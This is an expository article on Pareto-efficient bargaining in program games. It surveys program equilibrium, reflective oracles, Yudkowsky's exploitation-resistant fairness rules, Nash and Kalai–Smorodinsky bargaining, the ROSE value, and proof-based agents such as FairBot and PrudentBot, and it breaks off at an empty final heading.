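# Pareto-efficient bargaining among agents that can prove or simulate each other's behaviour

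## What is left to bargain over when agents can inspect each other's programs?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program to act for it, and each program can read the others before it acts. What one program does can therefore depend on what the others would do, so programs can keep to deals that ordinary players, choosing separately and with nobody to enforce a promise, could not. Many such deals are usually possible. Some leave every player worse off than another deal would, while others are efficient but favour some players heavily over others. Pareto-efficient bargaining in this setting means reaching a deal where no player could gain more without another losing, and doing so without exposing any player to exploitation.

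### One Prisoner's Dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a utility for each player at every combination of actions, which measures how much the player wants that outcome. Players may also choose a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their actions, and they then compare expected utilities. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined an equilibrium point, now called a Nash equilibrium, as a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy maximises that player's expected utility given the strategies of the others.

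In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Let player 1 cooperate with probability p and player 2 with probability q, and let their utilities be

U1 = 2q − p and U2 = 2p − q.

Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon used this version in *Cooperative Oracles*, a series of posts from 2017, in the instalment on nonexploited bargaining. With each player either cooperating or defecting for certain, the utilities (player 1's first) are:

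| | Player 2 cooperates (q = 1) | Player 2 defects (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates (p = 1) | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player 1 defects (p = 0) | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 controls only p, and raising p lowers U1, so player 1 does best with p = 0 whatever player 2 does. The same is true of player 2 and q. Mutual defection, (p, q) = (0, 0), is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. It gives both players 0, whereas both would get 1 at (1, 1).

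Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. An outcome is a Pareto optimum if the set under consideration contains no Pareto improvement on it. To find the Pareto optima of this game, suppose p changes by a and q by b. Player 1 is no worse off if 2b ≥ a, and player 2 is no worse off if 2a ≥ b. Unless a and b are both zero, both inequalities can hold only when a and b are both positive, so every Pareto improvement here has both players cooperating more often. That is impossible exactly when one of them already cooperates with certainty, so the Pareto optima are the outcomes with p = 1 or q = 1.

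One Pareto-optimal outcome is (1, 0), where player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 2. Pareto optimality is a test for waste, so a very unfair outcome can pass it. The Prisoner's Dilemma is awkward because its only equilibrium fails even this weak test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry quotes Howard Raiffa, one of the first to study such games, as thinking that economists probably knew this "for a long time before 1950".

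### Programs as conditional promises

Some theorists have argued that rational players should cooperate here anyway, because two players who know each other to be rational will reason alike, so each is choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. Whether similarity between the players is enough to justify that conclusion is controversial. In a program game, the players don't need to assume they are similar, because each program can inspect the other.

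Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from John von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose both players submit the program "if the two programs are identical, cooperate; otherwise defect". Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 1. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

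The construction extends to any finite game. Every player submits the same program text, which lists an agreed strategy for each player and, for each player, the strategies the others would use to push that player's utility as low as they can. If all the texts match, everyone plays the agreed strategies. If one text differs, the others punish the player who submitted it. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any strategies that leave no player below its punishment level.

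In the running game, that level is 0, since a player who faces a defector can always defect too. So there is a program equilibrium at every (p, q) where neither utility is negative, that is, where q ≥ p/2 and p ≥ q/2. Inspection makes full cooperation at (1, 1) stable, but it also makes many other outcomes stable, including (0, 0), (½, ½) and (1, 0.6).

Comparing texts is also fragile. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP, that cooperation turns into mutual defection if one file contains an extra space or a harmless rewording such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Barasz and colleagues likened a population of such programs to a war between cliques. To avoid this, players have to agree on the exact text beforehand, so they finish bargaining before any program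 runs.

Oesterheld nonetheless considers the setting a fairly literal model of some possible interactions between AI systems. For example, a charity that used an AI system to allocate its donations could publish the system's source code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, adds that program games can also model mutually transparent institutions and commitments.

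### Proving and predicting

More robust programs respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. They can work this out by proof or by prediction. A proof-based program searches a formal system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, for a proof of some statement about the other program's action. The simplest example in Barasz and colleagues is FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. A prediction-based program runs its opponent, or asks an oracle (an idealised device that answers questions no ordinary program could) how the opponent will behave. Cooper and colleagues favour programs that run their opponents, partly because these programs treat two opponents the same if they act the same.

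Naive simulation fails because if each program begins by running the other, every run starts another run and neither program ever decides. Unlimited computing power would not solve this, as *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows with the game of Matching Pennies. Player 1 wins if two coins show the same face, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that predict each other correctly. If player 1 shows heads, player 2 predicts this and shows tails, but player 1 predicts that and shows tails too, which contradicts the assumption that player 1 shows heads. Starting from tails leads to the same kind of contradiction.

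Fallenstein and colleagues avoided the contradiction by allowing probabilities. Their reflective oracle correctly answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves consult it, but may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the question.

### When every prediction comes true

If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have access to such an oracle, each can follow the rule "cooperate with the probability that the other player cooperates". Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 cooperate. Player 1's rule requires p = q, and player 2's rule requires q = p. These are the same equation, so p = q = t is a solution for every t from 0 to 1 inclusive. For example, if each player predicts that the other will cooperate with probability 0.3, each cooperates with probability 0.3, and both predictions are correct.

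Such an outcome is a fixed point, a set of behaviours in which every agent does what the others predicted when they chose their own behaviour. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) uses the matching players to show that one pair of programs can have a continuum of fixed points. At p = q = t each player gets 2t − t = t, so both rank the fixed points identically and like (1, 1) best. But their programs are equally consistent with (0, 0), where they are no better off than if neither could inspect the other.

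The size of the set depends on the rules. If player 1 still matches player 2's probability of cooperating, but player 2 cooperates only half as often as player 1, then p = q and q = p/2, so (0, 0) is the only solution. If player 2 instead cooperates with probability (1 + p)/2, the only solution is (1, 1).

A fixed point also does not have to be a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game. At (1, 1), player 1 would gain by lowering p if q stayed the same, but a matching opponent lowers q along with p.

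An earlier paper, *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011), studied programs whose behaviour depends on the programs that others submit. Barasz and colleagues describe its method as a search for fixed points, and object that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so the method does not give an algorithm for choosing an action. Matching Pennies between deterministic predictors, for example, has no fixed point. If programs may randomise and their responses are suitably continuous, Kakutani's theorem (1941) guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may still be several.

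### Kakutani's theorem

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to a region that is compact (it has finite extent and includes its own boundary) and convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it), such as the square of all pairs (p, q). A Kakutani map gives each point of the region a nonempty, convex set of permitted responses in the same region. The map must also have a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of points approaches a limit, and permitted responses to those points approach a limit too, then the second limit is a permitted response to the first. The theorem guarantees that at least one point is among its own permitted responses.

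A graph shows this in one dimension. The horizontal axis is a predicted probability x and the vertical axis is the response to it, both running from 0 to 1, and the response equals the prediction along the diagonal. A continuous response curve starts at the left edge on or above the diagonal and ends at the right edge on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The value of x where they meet is a fixed point.

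A curve with a jump could pass from one side of the diagonal to the other without meeting it, but the theorem's conditions prevent this. Consider a contrary program that outputs 1 when the predicted chance that it outputs 1 is below ½, and outputs 0 when that chance is above ½. Its graph runs along the top of the square and then drops to the bottom. The closed graph condition includes both 1 and 0 among the responses at x = ½, and convexity adds everything between them, so the graph gains a vertical segment that crosses the diagonal at ½. Fallenstein and colleagues discuss a program of this type, which queries the oracle about its own output and returns the opposite. With a suitable reflective oracle, the program outputs 1 half the time, and no contradiction arises.

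Nash had used the same theorem to prove that equilibria exist, with each player's best replies as the permitted responses. In the running game, best replies send every point of the square to (0, 0), which is therefore the only fixed point. The matching rule instead sends (p, q) to (q, p). If player 2 expects player 1 to cooperate with probability x, player 2 cooperates with probability x, and so player 1 does too. The response curve in the one-dimensional picture is therefore the diagonal, and every x is a fixed point. Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but gives no way to choose between several. Nash had already noted that, outside two-player games of pure conflict, different equilibria of the same game can give the players different payoffs.

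### Possibility, selection and division

One of three separate problems is making cooperation possible. Tennenholtz's programs solve it for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and proof-based and prediction-based programs solve it less rigidly.

Selecting a fixed point is a separate problem, and it can arise even when the players' interests don't conflict. Two matching players both want t = 1, but nothing in either program brings it about. Players who choose best replies face a similar problem when their game has more than one Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that for each equilibrium there is a reflective oracle with which the players play it, so the choice of oracle determines the outcome. Garrabrant proposed choosing the oracle for efficiency, so that matching players reach (1, 1). The programs still follow their source code and the oracle's answers are still accurate; efficiency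 is used only to choose among the fixed points that meet these conditions.

Pareto efficiency does not always single out one outcome. In an example from the instalment of *Cooperative Oracles* on nonexploited bargaining, player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Player 2 cooperates unconditionally, so q = 1, and player 1 accepts any outcome in which p is no greater than q, which allows every value of p. Player 1 gets 2 − p and player 2 gets 2p − 1, so any change in p helps one player and hurts the other. All of these outcomes are Pareto optimal, and the choice among them is arbitrary.

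Dividing the gains is hardest when both players care about the division and disagree. Suppose player 2 insists on (1, 0.6), which pays player 1 only 0.2 and player 2 1.4, while player 1 insists on the reverse, (0.6, 1). Both outcomes are Pareto optimal, and both players prefer either one to mutual defection. But if the players write these demands into programs of Tennenholtz's type, the programs differ, so both defect as punishment and both players get 0.

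Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* that an agent known to accept such lopsided bargains will receive no other offers. The players also can't find a fair division by comparing their utilities. Multiplying all of the first player's utilities by ten would change none of its choices, but it would turn (1, 1), which looks fair because the numbers are equal, into (10, 1). Yudkowsky therefore assumed that the agent already has some notion of a fair outcome and asked how it should treat agents with a different one.

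### Chronology

The idea of programs that read each other predates the term "program equilibrium". In the 1980s Ken Binmore modelled players as Turing machines (idealised computers) that exchange numerical encodings of themselves before play, but still judged cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Van der Hoek and colleagues credit Howard's 1988 paper with introducing program equilibrium and Tennenholtz's 2004 paper with formalising it.

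In his post on fairness, which came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky already assumed that agents could make provability-based agreements. Barasz and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, set out that method in January 2014, building on Vladimir Slepnev's unpublished proof that FairBot cooperates with itself. Reflective oracles followed in 2015.

In June 2017 Garrabrant announced cooperative oracles, intended to select efficient fixed points and formalize Yudkowsky's style of bargaining. Another instalment of *Cooperative Oracles* introduced stratified Pareto optima, which prevent every outcome with p = q from counting as efficient just because a spectator with no influence has hostile preferences. Garrabrant then stopped writing the series because a coauthor was turning it into a formal paper. Garrabrant later referred readers to the pseudonymous Diffractor,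 whose 2018 continuation applied stratified Pareto optima to the oracles.

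## How can an agent accept an unequal deal without inviting exploitation?

An agent that accepts any deal better than no deal invites lopsided offers, but one that rejects every deal it considers unfair risks getting nothing from agents who honestly disagree about what is fair. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that an agent may accept less than its fair share, provided the other side also gets less than it would have from the fair deal.

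### Four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The players play four rounds and know each other's source code, so they can make binding agreements. If both defect in every round, their totals are (8, 8), with player 1's total first. If both cooperate in every round, their totals are (12, 12).

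Suppose player 1 finds that player 2's program will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, as long as player 1 cooperates in all four. That deal pays player 1 9 points and player 2 14. If player 1 refuses, both defect throughout and get 8 each. The deal is Pareto optimal and gives player 1 one more point than refusing, but Yudkowsky considers it obvious that player 1 should refuse. Player 2 can read player 1's program too, and has no reason to offer 12, the payoff from full mutual cooperation, to an agent that will settle for 9.

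Now suppose player 2 isn't trying to exploit anyone, but sincerely thinks that (12, 12) favours player 1 too much. Yudkowsky puts player 2's idea of a fair deal at (11, 13), which is slightly more than this game can pay. The efficient deal that gives player 2 a total of 13 is (10.5, 13). Player 1 could respond in several ways, and each creates a different incentive for future opponents:

| Player 1's response | Payoffs | Effect on player 2, compared with (12, 12) |
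|---|---|---|
| Accept player 2's idea of fairness | 10.5, 13 | gains 1 |
| Refuse any unequal deal | 8, 8 | loses 4 |
| Accept only a deal that is worse for both | 10, 11 | loses 1 |

Accepting (10.5, 13) would reward opponents for skewing their idea of fairness. Refusing removes the reward, but leaves player 1 with a third less than it could have had. If player 1 accepts (10, 11) instead, player 2 still does worse than it would have done by agreeing to (12, 12), so nobody gains by pretending to hold player 2's view. Player 2 can likewise accept this deal, because player 1 gets less than the 10.5 that player 2 considers fair. No sequence of four rounds gives exactly (10, 11), but a lottery over (12, 12), (8, 8) and (9, 14) with probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2 has those expected payoffs.

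An agent should do worse than its fair outcome only if its opponent also does worse than that outcome. If bargaining fails, the agent should do worse than the Nash equilibrium only if its opponent does too. This rules out paying blackmail, which leaves the victim worse off and the blackmailer better off than if they had made no deal.

### How the two sides meet

Yudkowsky suggests that an agent list the deals it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair and getting worse for both players, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). The list should stop well short of the Nash equilibrium, which remains as a last resort. The other agent does the same, starting from the deal it considers fair, and they should find a deal that both accept unless one of them has an extreme view of fairness. The agent must not tailor its list to the opponent in a way that rewards skewed claims about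 what is fair.

In that list, the other player loses 1 for every 2 that the agent loses. With the same ratio in the four-round game, player 1 accepts (10, 11). If player 2 also uses this ratio, starting from (10.5, 13), the best deal that both accept gives them about (9.33, 10.67). Both players get more than 8, but player 2 would have got 12 if it had shared player 1's idea of fairness.

Player 1 would also have done better here by giving way, since it would have got 10.5. But if its program conceded to sincere claims of 13, other opponents would make the same claim insincerely.

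The penalty also has to still work when the opponent can make deals elsewhere. In Yudkowsky's example, a buyer thinks a seller's price for paperclips is too high. Selling the buyer half as many at a lower price doesn't penalize the buyer if a shop next door will make the same offer, because the buyer can get the other half there and pay less in total.

### Giving each player what the other thinks fair

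In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler rule, under which each player gets the amount the other thinks it should get. In the four-round game, player 2 thinks player 1 should get 10.5, and player 1 thinks player 2 should get 12, so the outcome is (10.5, 12).

This is a Pareto improvement on (9.33, 10.67). Any agent that follows Yudkowsky's principle refuses to let its opponent profit from a skewed claim, so in a dispute like this one player 1 can get at most 10.5 and player 2 at most 12. Armstrong's rule gives both players their maximum. It also removes the gain from skewing, since what a player claims for itself doesn't affect what it receives.

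But a player's view of what the other deserves doesn't affect its own payoff either. Player 2 gets 12 whether it assigns 10.5 or only 8 to player 1. One commenter imagined agents called "pirates", who maximise their own payoff and break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other player. Under Armstrong's rule, a pirate has no reason to be generous, and a slightly spiteful agent can harm the other player without lowering its own payoff. A player could also use its assignment as a threat, offering to raise the other's share in return for a larger share of its own. Armstrong had already noted that blackmail could return if the players then negotiated over the value the rule leaves unclaimed. Another commenter replied that every system has this weakness, even a coin toss that lets the winner dictate the outcome, since each player can promise to be a kinder dictator if the other promises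 the same.

A small penalty fixes the problem with pirates. If player 2 loses k for every unit by which player 1 falls below its fair payoff, any positive k deters a pirate. Deterring an agent willing to give up 0.05 of its own utility to lower player 1's by a whole unit requires a k above 0.05. If both players use k = 0.1, they meet at about (10.38, 11.84), which keeps most of the advantage of Armstrong's rule. Commenters who worked through the incentives expected agents who understood each other perfectly to reduce k towards zero and so approach Armstrong's outcome. With noise or mutual suspicion, a larger penalty is safer.

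### Refusing with some probability

Even without a list of intermediate deals, an agent can penalize an unfair offer by accepting it only some of the time. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a way to split a sum of money with a responder, who can accept the split or refuse it and leave both with nothing.

Let the sum be 100 dollars and let the responder consider 50 fair. It accepts any offer of 50 or more, and it refuses a lower offer x with probability

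y(50 − x)/(100 − x), where y is between 1 and 2.

The proposer keeps 100 − x if the responder accepts, so its expected payoff is

(100 − x) − y(50 − x).

At y = 1, the proposer's expected payoff is 50 for every x. The proposer gains nothing by offering less than half, but it loses nothing either, so a pirate could offer 0 and still expect 50. Strict deterrence therefore needs y above 1, so that each dollar the proposer withholds from an even split costs it y − 1 dollars on average. At y = 2, the proposer expects exactly x, the amount it offered. With a higher y, the formula would give rejection probabilities above 1 for the lowest offers.

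Suppose the proposer sincerely believes a 60/40 split is fair and offers 40 dollars. At y = 1 the responder refuses with probability 10/60, or 1/6, so the proposer expects 60 × 5/6 = 50 dollars and the responder expects 40 × 5/6 = 33.33. The expected payoffs fall to 49 and 32.67 at y = 1.1, and to 40 and 26.67 at y = 2. A responder who always refused less than 50 would leave both with nothing. Refusing only some of the time, at y = 1, loses an average of 16.67 dollars, all of it borne by the responder when compared with an equal split.

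Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, gave a similar rule for splitting 10 dollars, under which the responder accepts an offer q below 5 with probability (5/(10 − q))^1.01. With an exponent of 1, this would be the rule above at y = 1. The extra 0.01 makes low offers slightly less profitable for the proposer than an even split, so an offer of 4 dollars leaves the proposer with slightly less than 5 dollars on average.

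Proposers need protection as well. Standard game theory advises a responder to take 1 dollar rather than nothing, but a responder whose program visibly refused anything below 9 dollars could pressure the proposer into accepting the small share instead. If the proposer gives in, everyone will want to submit that program. Yudkowsky suggests offering 9 dollars half the time and 1 dollar otherwise, which leaves the stubborn responder with an average of 4.50, less than it would get from a fair split. This only makes sense if someone might have designed the responder to be stubborn. A farmer shouldn't refuse a poor harvest, for example, because nobody designed the field to bargain.

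People also refuse lower offers more often. The table uses acceptance rates that *Ultimatum Game* reports from one experimental paper on dividing 10 dollars. The last column gives the value of y that would produce the same refusal rate under the formula above.

| Offer | Accepted | Proposer's expected payoff | Implied y |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | – |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 1.26 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 1.93 |
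| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 1.95 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 1.80 |

These responders were close to the harsh end of the range, where a proposer could expect roughly what it had offered, except that they were much more forgiving of 4-dollar offers. Participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking accepted 4 dollars 92% of the time. This gave proposers 5.52 dollars on average, compared with 4.95 for an equal split, so they could profitably exploit that group by offering one dollar less than half.

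Yudkowsky suggests that it may make sense to refuse low offers more often when some responders in the population are too lenient. Suppose most responders accept 3 dollars with probability 0.7, which gives the proposer an expected 4.90 dollars, while a minority of "doves" accept it with probability 0.9, which gives the proposer 6.30. If more than 1 responder in 14 is a dove, offering 3 dollars is better for the proposer than offering 5. The ordinary responders then receive low offers because of the doves, and must refuse more often to stop them. The right penalty therefore depends on the population, and no value of y just above 1 is safe in every population.

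### Where the fair point comes from

All of these rules take the fair outcome as given. Yudkowsky hoped that working out how agents should use the fair outcome might show which outcome it must be. Fairness can't be defined as an equal split, because what counts as equal depends on the units chosen for each player's utility.

In the four-round game, splitting the gains over (8, 8) equally gives (12, 12). If we double all of player 1's utilities, equal gains require player 2 to gain twice as much as player 1 on the original scale. The efficient deal that achieves this is (10.5, 13), the deal player 2 considered fair. The players could therefore have disagreed about what was fair only because they measured player 1's utility in different units.

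Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, found a rule that doesn't depend on the units. If d1 and d2 are the utilities that the players get without an agreement, the Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome, at least as good as disagreement for both, that maximises

(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2).

Doubling one player's utilities doubles the product of the players' gains at every outcome, so the same outcome still has the largest product. In the four-round game the product is 16 at (12, 12), 12.5 at (10.5, 13) and 6 at (9, 14), so the Nash solution is (12, 12), the outcome player 1 favours.

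Nash derived the formula from a few assumptions. The feasible utilities must form a compact convex set, which lotteries between deals help to ensure. The solution must be efficient, and in a symmetric problem it must treat the players equally, which Nash interpreted as equal bargaining skill. It must also stay the same if the players lose options they wouldn't have chosen. To see why these conditions are enough, set the disagreement utilities to zero and rescale so that the outcome with the largest product of utilities is (1, 1). Because the set is convex, no feasible outcome then has utilities that sum to more than 2, so the set fits inside a larger symmetric square with (1, 1) in the middle of one side. The only efficient and symmetric point in the square is (1, 1), and it remains the solution when the extra options are removed.

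The condition about lost options is the most doubtful, because an option that greatly favours one player may be useful as a bargaining chip even if nobody expects to choose it. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces Nash's condition with the requirement that a player not lose when the options improve in its favour. The resulting four axioms lead to a different unique solution, which gives both players the same fraction of the largest gain each could have had without making the other worse off than under disagreement.

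These rules can give different answers even for a problem as simple as dividing 100 dollars. Suppose player 1's utility is proportional to its money, while player 2's utility is the square root of its money, so each extra dollar adds less to player 2's utility than the one before. The Nash solution gives player 1 66.67 dollars and player 2 33.33. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 61.80 and 38.20. Two reasonable agents who had adopted different axioms would each think the other's proposal unfair.

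In the same example, player 2 might lie, because both rules would give it 50 dollars if it claimed that its utility was proportional to money. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, recalled an earlier proof that, under a few further assumptions, every bargaining system with Pareto-optimal outcomes rewards lying in some situations. Calculating the disagreement point from the players' reported utilities doesn't remove this incentive. Reading source code may not help much either, since a player could submit a program that really pursues the false utilities. According to Yudkowsky, the penalty for unfair deals was a response to Armstrong's proof. It gives up a little efficiency to remove the incentive to distort one's idea of fairness.

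### Threats and the ROSE value

Nash's paper assumed that neither player could affect the other without the other's consent. In many games they can, and a player can try to improve its share by making the outcome of disagreement worse. The ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction"), proposed in 2022, is meant to resist such threats. It assumes that the players can pay each other and measure their utilities in the same currency.

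Let T be the largest total that the two players can produce. Suppose player 1 moves first, and player 2 would otherwise just do what is best for itself in reply. Player 1 can pay player 2 barely enough to choose the reply with the largest total instead. Let S1 be the most that player 1 can secure in this way, and let S2 be the most that player 2 can secure when it moves first. The second mover claims whatever is left of T. Averaging over both orders gives

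V1 = (T + S1 − S2)/2 and V2 = (T + S2 − S1)/2.

For example, suppose player 1 can only make payments, while player 2 chooses between an action with payoffs (0, 6) and one with payoffs (10, 4). The largest total is 14. Player 2 can get 6 without help, so S1 = 8 and S2 = 6, and the ROSE values are (8, 6). Player 1 pays player 2 exactly 2, to make up for what player 2 loses by taking the action player 1 prefers.

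Player 2 now gains a weapon that can destroy 100 units of player 1's utility at no cost to player 2. If the players treated firing it as the disagreement outcome and split the gains equally, the result would change from (4, 10) to (−46, 60). The ROSE values stay at (8, 6). Firing doesn't raise player 2's payoff, and it reduces the total by the amount player 1 loses, so player 2 can't extract any more by moving first.

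This protection has limits. A player can still profit from an action that harms the other player unless that player gives way, although the profit depends on what the threatener wins, not on how much damage it threatens. The ROSE value can also give little to people who have already incurred their costs. A baker who has already made a loaf, and whose only alternative is to throw it away, gets about a cent for it. To recover the cost of the ingredients, the baker has to make the deal before baking.

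The ROSE value is also closely related to Armstrong's rule. Suppose each player says that the other deserves only what it would get by moving second. Armstrong's rule then gives player 1 T − S2 and player 2 T − S1, and splitting the remainder equally produces the ROSE values. But because this result is efficient, Armstrong's proof suggests that a player can still gain by misreporting its utilities wherever the proof's other assumptions hold.

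If the players have no common currency, the ROSE approach uses exchange rates between their utilities that depend on the outcome being considered. As a result, some bargaining problems have several ROSE outcomes, and two agents that both accept ROSE may prefer different ones. They could bargain repeatedly over which to choose, with less at stake each time, or apply Yudkowsky's penalties to the remaining difference.

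## How do agents that prove facts about each other agree on a division?

Yudkowsky's principle specifies which unequal deals an agent can safely accept, but two programs still have to arrive at the same deal. Proof-based programs work well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is only one obvious deal. When there are several, the programs also have to consider them in compatible orders.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

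FairBot is a program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will. It searches for that proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about what programs do because a program is a text, and any text can be encoded as a number. The notation □S stands for the statement "PA proves S".

As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It is harder to see what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot. Mutual cooperation looks consistent, but so does mutual defection, with each program defecting because it found no proof that the other would cooperate. Löb's theorem, from 1955, settles the matter:

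If PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S.

The formula □S → S means that if S has a proof, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this formula only when it can also prove S itself. For example, if S is the false statement 0 = 1, then □S → S means that PA is consistent, so PA could prove its own consistency only if it also proved 0 = 1.

Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to two separately written FairBots. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and let B be the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

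1. From the two programs' code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. PA therefore proves that if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both searches succeed, so both programs cooperate. This happens because FairBot looks for a proof that the other program cooperates. If each program instead looked for a proof that the other defects, defected if it found one, and cooperated otherwise, the same argument would show that both defect.

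FairBot is a modal agent, meaning that its action depends on which statements about the other agents a formal system can prove. The matching players described earlier had a continuum of fixed points, but Barasz and colleagues proved that two modal agents always have exactly one. The designers therefore determine the outcome when they choose what each agent tries to prove.

FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different programming languages and, in many cases, different formal systems. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) emphasise in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that FairBots' programmers need not have coordinated in advance, whereas Tennenholtz's matching programs require such coordination.

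### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem guarantees that the proofs exist, but it gives little sense of how a player could reason its way to cooperation. The 2026 post *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* makes the reasoning explicit by defining fairness in terms of betrayal. A player betrays its opponent if it defects even though there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. A fair player cooperates if and only if it has a proof that its opponent won't betray it.

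Let x and y be the statements that players 1 and 2 cooperate. If player 1 is fair, it cooperates exactly when □(□x → y) is true, meaning that PA proves "if player 1 provably cooperates, then player 2 cooperates". Two fair players cooperate for the following reasons:

1. Suppose there is a proof that player 2 cooperates. Betrayal requires defection, so there is also a proof that player 2 won't betray player 1. Player 1 is fair, so it cooperates. This means that player 1 never betrays player 2.
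2. PA can carry out the argument in step 1, so there is a proof that player 1 won't betray player 2. Player 2 is fair, so it cooperates.
3. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that player 1 cooperates.

The argument uses only elementary facts about proofs, such as that PA can verify any proof it contains. It rests on a construction by James Payor, which *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) presents as a lemma. The lemma is that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. In the proof, x implies □x → x, so □x implies □(□x → x), which by assumption implies x. PA has now proved □x → x, so □(□x → x) holds, and the assumption again gives x. By the post's estimate, this takes about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for a route that first proves Löb's theorem.

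The lemma also works for groups. Let x be the statement that everyone cooperates. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* interprets □x → x as trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. If each member cooperates whenever it can prove that the group is trustworthy, then by the lemma everyone cooperates.

One commenter objected that an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so an agent following this rule would also cooperate if it could prove that no proof of cooperation exists. PA cannot prove this if it is consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that PA cannot prove some statement would also prove that PA is consistent, and a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency.

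The new definition is equivalent to the old one, but proving this still requires Löb's theorem. Elementary rules are enough to show that a player who is fair in the new sense cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent does, as FairBot does. For the converse, suppose player 1 is a FairBot and PA proves □x → y. If PA proved y, player 1 would provably cooperate, so □y implies □x, which implies y. PA therefore proves □y → y, and y follows by Löb's theorem. Payor had hoped that the construction would work in cases where Löb's theorem does not, but acknowledged in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) that its core mechanism resembles the theorem.

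### PrudentBot and stronger theories

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. With the payoffs used earlier, FairBot gets 1 from that match and could have got 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

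CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and no program can exploit it.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PrudentBot needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when its search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. PA+1 can prove that this search fails, but PA can't, since doing so would establish PA's own consistency.

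A modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it can't replace PrudentBot, which also tests how its opponent treats DefectBot. If the simpler agent provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return, and the agent can't tell FairBot from CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues defend taking advantage of CooperateBot. They point out that a cold virus could be modelled as a CooperateBot because it "chooses" not to make its host sicker, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

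Small differences in the strength of the agents' theories can prevent cooperation. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) described a program that cooperates if and only if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This program cooperates with itself and can't be exploited, yet PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot tests in PA+1 whether its opponent defects against DefectBot, and proving this about the program requires the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 can't prove. A stronger theory for the test would solve this problem, and Barasz and colleagues note that it would add potential partners without making PrudentBot less safe. Even so, *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) describes agreements based on Löb's theorem as very fragile, because an agent's choice between two theories shouldn't matter much if it is confident that both are sound.

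### Proofs of limited length

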